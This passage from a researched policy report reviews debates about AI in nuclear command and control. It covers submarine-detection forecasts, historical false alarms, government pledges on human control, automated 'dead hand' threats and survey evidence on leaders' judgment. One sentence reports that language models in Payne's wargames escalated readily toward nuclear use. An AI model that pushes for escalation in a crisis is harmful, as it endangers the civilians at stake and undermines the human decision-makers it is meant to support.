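Bradbury and colleagues use the 71% figure, the lowest of the four, for an adversary looking for Western missile submarines, because geography has favored the West. This makes it the most relevant figure for the American deterrent. The team later wrote in ANU Reporter's *Progress in detection tech could render submarines useless by the 2050s* that their certainty was above 70%, but two of the four results do not meet that standard.

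These results depend largely on the inputs. Most of the opinions the team drew from the publications put the chance of success at 90%. The team cited a paper on identifying sharks from DNA in seawater as evidence that new sensors will detect the next generation of submarines, and rated that outcome 90% likely. A single 2015 report by Clark supplies evidence on eight of the ten factors. Bajema cited the same report in 2022 and interviewed Clark in 2024, so her articles are not independent support for the forecast. The team acknowledged that its numbers could give a false sense of precision. An earlier report from the same university project, by the naval historian Norman Friedman, concluded that missile submarines would probably become less vulnerable.

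In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Eli Sanchez (2026), a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines the technologies one by one and concludes that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades. He uses order-of-magnitude calculations, which are rough estimates of whether a method falls short by a factor of two or a factor of a thousand. In an earlier summary of the research, Sanchez explains that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the current limits on detection. Lidar and space-based sensors would need advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future.

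He found one real improvement, the use of AI to process passive sonar signals. He judges the gain to be evolutionary because published algorithms have not shown more than that. This is the least certain part of his conclusion, since navies keep their best work secret and AI is improving quickly. But better software cannot recover a signal that never reached the sensor, and it cannot put a weapon within range of a submarine.

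The two forecasts partly address different questions, since a navy might detect submarines fairly often in the 2050s and still be unable to destroy a large fleet at once. The forecasts do conflict over sensors, because Bradbury and colleagues count on scientific discoveries that nobody can yet describe, while Sanchez asks what known physics allows. His method gives stronger evidence about the next two decades, but neither method gives much evidence about a discovery that might be made in 2045.

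Bajema's 2022 article is close to the Australian forecast, and her 2024 article falls between that forecast and Sanchez's conclusion. Her emphasis on countermeasures and practical limits fits with his conclusion, but she also writes that AI can "easily" spot the subtle changes a passing submarine causes, and that quantum sensors promise greater sensitivity and accuracy. Sanchez's study, which came out after both articles, counts against both statements, at least as evidence that missile submarines are in danger.

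### Press coverage

Journalists mostly repeated the alarming parts of Bajema's articles, and three of the pieces that drew on them do not name her. National Security Journal's *Nowhere to Hide* quotes the 2022 article on lidar and magnetic detection. It also reports that the Australian researchers expect many submarines to be "found and sunk" by 2050, although they forecast only detection. The same writer, Brent Eastwood, was more careful in 19FortyFive's *Navy Submarines Have a New Stealth Problem They Never 'Heard' Coming*. He quotes the article's interview with Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, who thinks stealth will be difficult to sustain. But Eastwood says the new technology is at least a decade or two away.

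TechRadar covered the 2024 article for technology readers in *Could AI soon make dozens of billion-dollar nuclear stealth attack submarines*, which discusses whether AI could make such submarines more expensive and obsolete. The piece lists several of the countermeasures but suggests that they may help only temporarily. It leaves out Bajema's conclusion that practical problems may matter more to AUKUS than the loss of stealth.

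## Is human judgment a sufficient safeguard, and how was her analysis received?

Bajema wants people to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but in her main writings on AI she recommends human control more than she argues for it. In her 2022 article she warned against removing oversight to gain speed, and in 2025 she and Zarka called for international norms on human control.

Bajema's writing on the flaws of AI software supplies much of the missing argument. Others in the field add that a person can doubt an alarm for reasons no engineer anticipated and choose to wait.

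### The false alarm of September 1983

Supporters of human control usually cite a Soviet false alarm on 26 September 1983. Just after midnight, computers at a warning center near Moscow reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very tense. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system. Ground radar detected no missiles. Investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellites' sensors had registered as rocket exhaust.

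Petrov used knowledge the computers did not have about how a war would probably begin and how reliable the equipment was. His skepticism also made statistical sense, since most alarms are false when real attacks are very rare.

But Petrov could not launch anything. Senior officers and political leaders would have had to act on his report, and nobody knows what they would have done if he had called the attack real. He later admitted that he had never been sure, and another officer might have trusted the screen. People remember the case because it ended well, so it cannot show how often officers judge correctly. It is also weak evidence about machine learning because the software followed fixed rules. A modern model might handle reflected sunlight better, or fail on something else.

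Identifying an American false alarm depended less on one man's intuition. In November 1979, a training scenario ran by mistake on NORAD's live computers, which displayed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar sites and found no missiles. They needed a few minutes and evidence that had not passed through those computers. If AI processes the data from every sensor, future officers may have no such evidence.

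### What governments have promised

Several governments have endorsed human control, in terms that differ in important ways:

- In 2022 France, Britain and the United States told the United Nations that they would keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. They did not mention AI.
- In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not binding.
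- Section 1638 of the US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

The word "informing" makes the 2022 promise much broader than the Biden–Xi statement. Read literally, the promise covers the warning and intelligence that reach a president as well as the order itself. According to an article in the Arms Control Association's journal, American officials put a similar sentence in the draft of an international declaration on military AI, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

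Donald Trump set a new general policy on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He ordered agencies to adopt AI faster, make sure it is reliable and controllable, and hold commanders accountable for its use. The text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it rescinds Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and "associated guidance". A framework that accompanied Biden's memorandum barred agencies from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. Trump therefore appears to have withdrawn that rule, though Section 1638 does not depend on it. He also ordered a classified annex, which could deal with nuclear weapons.

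Specialists disagree about the memorandum's direction. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a shift toward caution, partly because of the memorandum's testing requirements. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, where Nguyen and Horowitz give separate assessments, Horowitz finds more continuity than change but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible use. Klare and Horowitz are both discussing military AI in general. The memorandum's silence on nuclear weapons leaves more room for interpretation than Biden's rule did.

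Congress may settle part of the question. A Senate committee finished a draft defense bill on 10 June that would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier. The draft would also create a record of failures and near misses in military AI and give the Pentagon's testing office a larger role, although the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

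The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) called in November for security agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Verification would be difficult because, although inspectors can count missile silos, satellites would not detect an update that changed what a government's software does.

### Influence before the order

John Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argued in the Arms Control Association's journal in September 2025 that a president can make the final launch decision and still have little control over what leads up to it. The decision follows a process of monitoring, planning and consultation that may last minutes or weeks. AI in an intelligence system or a conventional weapon can affect that process at many points, and the leaders may not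 know it.

In a hypothetical case where nobody has delegated a decision to a machine, an image model labels some trucks as missile launchers with 70% confidence. An analyst asks a language model to summarize the finding, and the summary omits the percentage. Another program then treats the summary as confirmation of the original image. By the time officers brief the president, two sources seem to agree, although both come from one uncertain label.

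Shanahan wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Bajema and Zarka wrote in the same month that several states were already testing or deploying it there. These statements conflict unless the writers define NC3 differently. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command described AI as integral to the command's mission, for analyzing large streams of data (quoted in Daryl Kimball, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Arms Control Association, 2026). Such data analysis falls within Shanahan's concern under either definition.

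A year after his article, Shanahan said in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026) that developments in AI had made the risks worse. He now emphasizes that AI increasingly takes actions as well as supplying information.

Shanahan does not reject human control on these grounds. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and to study how AI in conventional systems could affect nuclear decisions. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams argues that human control is insufficient when leaders depend on AI assessments or need AI to keep up with events. She proposes a regular, independent review of every way a nuclear weapon could go off by accident, through misjudgment or without authorization.

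Reviewers with enough time and access could find the double counting in the example above, while a president with a few minutes almost certainly could not. But the reviewers would be examining the system as it stood on a certain date, and a supplier might replace the model months later. Williams acknowledges that AI weakens the assumption that engineers can test a system adequately before using it. Governments would probably have to repeat part of the review after every major update.

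### Weak judgment in a crisis

Better information might not be enough, because people can make terrible decisions with accurate facts. Paul Slovic, a psychologist known for his work on risk perception, and Herbert Lin, who studies security and technology at Stanford University, make this case in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They emphasize psychic numbing, the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims.

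Their evidence comes from a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults, described in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). Respondents read about a winnable ground war with Iran. A nuclear strike on a city could end the war sooner, with no more American troops killed. Some respondents could choose a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and others could choose one that would kill 2 million. Later, everyone saw both strikes side by side.

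| Nuclear options shown | Support for killing 100,000 | Support for killing 2 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| One strike | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| Both strikes | About 35% | 5.1% |

Among respondents who saw only one strike, support was just 4 percentage points lower when the strike caused twenty times as many deaths. When respondents compared the two strikes, only 5.1% chose the larger one, but 40% chose one or the other. Slovic and Lin argue that the larger strike made the smaller one look acceptable. That effect seems modest, and it is less notable than the indifference to scale. About 35% chose the smaller strike in the comparison, against 31.6% support among people who saw it alone.

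The respondents were ordinary citizens with nothing at stake. A president would have advisers and might feel the responsibility more heavily, but would also be frightened and short of time. The experiment did not involve AI, so Slovic and Lin's claim about AI is an argument rather than a finding. They expect AI to deliver warnings and interpretations faster than people can absorb them. In one of their hypothetical cases, a system correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official mistakes the movement for a threat, an error that more accurate software would not prevent.

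Poor human judgment is not by itself a reason to hand the decision to a machine, since the language models in Payne's games also escalated readily. Slovic and Lin want institutions that protect leaders from their worst impulses, and *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* recommends safeguards, training and decision-support systems designed around the limits of human thinking. Software might even help by showing the likely famine and the non-nuclear alternatives next to every strike option.

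The way officials present the options also matters. Slovic and Lin note that the Pentagon is reviewing how to give the president more nuclear options in a crisis, and fear this will make nuclear use more likely. A longer list could make a limited strike look moderate beside the larger ones.

American procedure also gives the decision to one person. A rule that requires "human control" still allows an exhausted president acting alone to order a launch. Requiring a second official to agree would give some protection against one person's panic, but it would take time, and the official might be dead or out of reach.

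### The appeal of an automated threat

Some governments may see an advantage in giving up human control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, begin with the well-known problem that a nuclear-armed rival has good reason to suspect a leader's threat is a bluff, because carrying it out would probably start a war that destroyed both countries. The longstanding norm against using nuclear weapons makes the threat even less believable. If a machine would carry out the threat automatically, the leader's reluctance would no longer matter. This helps explain why the British politicians and members of the public in their survey took Russia's automated threat more seriously.

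The Soviet Union built a partly similar system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. It monitored for signs of a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, passed launch authority to a lower-level officer. It was meant to guarantee retaliation, though a person still took the last step. Two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand. Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried that an aggressor could use automation to protect a conquest, as Russia does in their survey scenario.

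For this to work, the other side must believe that the machine is switched on and that nobody will switch it off. Survey respondents were told that the threat was automated, but a real government would have to convince its enemies, and a skeptical enemy might still assume that someone had kept an off switch.

If the system really had no off switch, its owner could not stop a launch after a misunderstanding. If such a system had a 1% chance of firing in error each year, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over ten years would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. A government could reduce this risk by activating the system only in a crisis, but false or ambiguous signals are especially likely then.

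A state that keeps humans in control thus gives up a possible bargaining tool in return for protection against its own errors. A shared ban would make this trade-off more attractive because rivals would give up the tool too, but each side would have to trust a promise about software it cannot inspect.

### The likelier dangers

P. W. Singer, whom Bajema interviewed about submarine decoys, thinks the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts from more realistic problems. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), he argues that no political leader would let AI make the most important decision of their life. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can authorize a launch. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved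 nuclear decisions. He adds that nuclear forces mostly aim at large targets chosen in advance, so they need AI less than armies that hunt moving targets.

These are good reasons to consider a fully automated launch unlikely in the near future, but they do not rule it out. The Soviet leadership was willing to delegate authority in advance, at least to an officer in a bunker, and a secret program would not appear in published requests for proposals.

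Singer would rather have governments work on arms races, misperception and weapons that leave leaders less time to decide. His priority is regulating hypersonic gliders, which maneuver on the way to their targets and which he says could reduce decision time to single-digit minutes. But rockets launch long-range gliders, and infrared satellites can detect the heat of those launches as they would any other missile's. The glider's lower path delays detection by ground radar, and its maneuvers conceal its target. For a country with good warning satellites, uncertainty about the target might therefore be a bigger problem than lost time.

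Singer's criticism hardly applies to Bajema's analysis. Her scenarios begin with automated missile defenses and fabricated information, and in both, people misread events under pressure. He also doesn't show that money spent studying AI launch decisions would otherwise have gone to the dangers he considers more likely. His political argument is stronger. Biden and Xi could easily agree not to do something neither wanted to do, and such an agreement may leave the impression that they have dealt with the problem.

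The Pentagon's current priorities give him some support. In 2024 Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command offered both opportunities and risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) report that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although efforts continue in areas such as cybersecurity for NC3. They also see modest progress on human control and welcome the Biden–Xi statement as a first step they had recommended. This updates their earlier view more than it reverses it. It is only partly reassuring, since intelligence analysis and planning are where Shanahan expects AI to influence nuclear decisions without leaders noticing.

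### Citations, invitations and criticism

Other specialists know Bajema's work, but there is little evidence of whether they agree with it. In an endnote to his 2025 article for the Arms Control Association, Shanahan cites "Will AI Steal Submarines' Stealth?", along with research by James Johnson, Vincent Boulanin and others, as an example of a growing literature, but he does not discuss her argument. He also warns that AI able to locate missile submarines reliably could encourage pre-emptive strikes. Bajema has a similar concern, but the idea is common in the field and he does not attribute it to her.

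She has also spoken to officials. In *Experts Discuss Emerging Challenges to NATO Nuclear Deterrence*, Notte and Bajema (2024) announced that Bajema and Hanna Notte, a colleague at the Martin Center, had both addressed NATO's annual Nuclear Policy Symposium in Skopje, North Macedonia, that April. NATO listed escalation management, strategic communications and emerging challenges for nuclear deterrence among the topics. The invitation suggests that the organizers valued her expertise, but it does not show that NATO adopted her views, and the announcement does not describe what she said. The Pentagon agency that sponsored her 2025 study likewise did not endorse its conclusions. Praise for her thriller *Rescind Order* would be even weaker evidence of support for her analysis, because readers judge thrillers on suspense as well as plausibility.

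No extended critique of her work on AI and nuclear risk has been found. Sanchez's study of submarine detection contradicts some of her statements about sensors, but he is arguing against the broader claim that the oceans will become transparent. The lack of criticism is hard to interpret because Bajema makes many of her points briefly, and other specialists have made the same points at greater length. An opponent would have more to answer in a book such as Johnson's.
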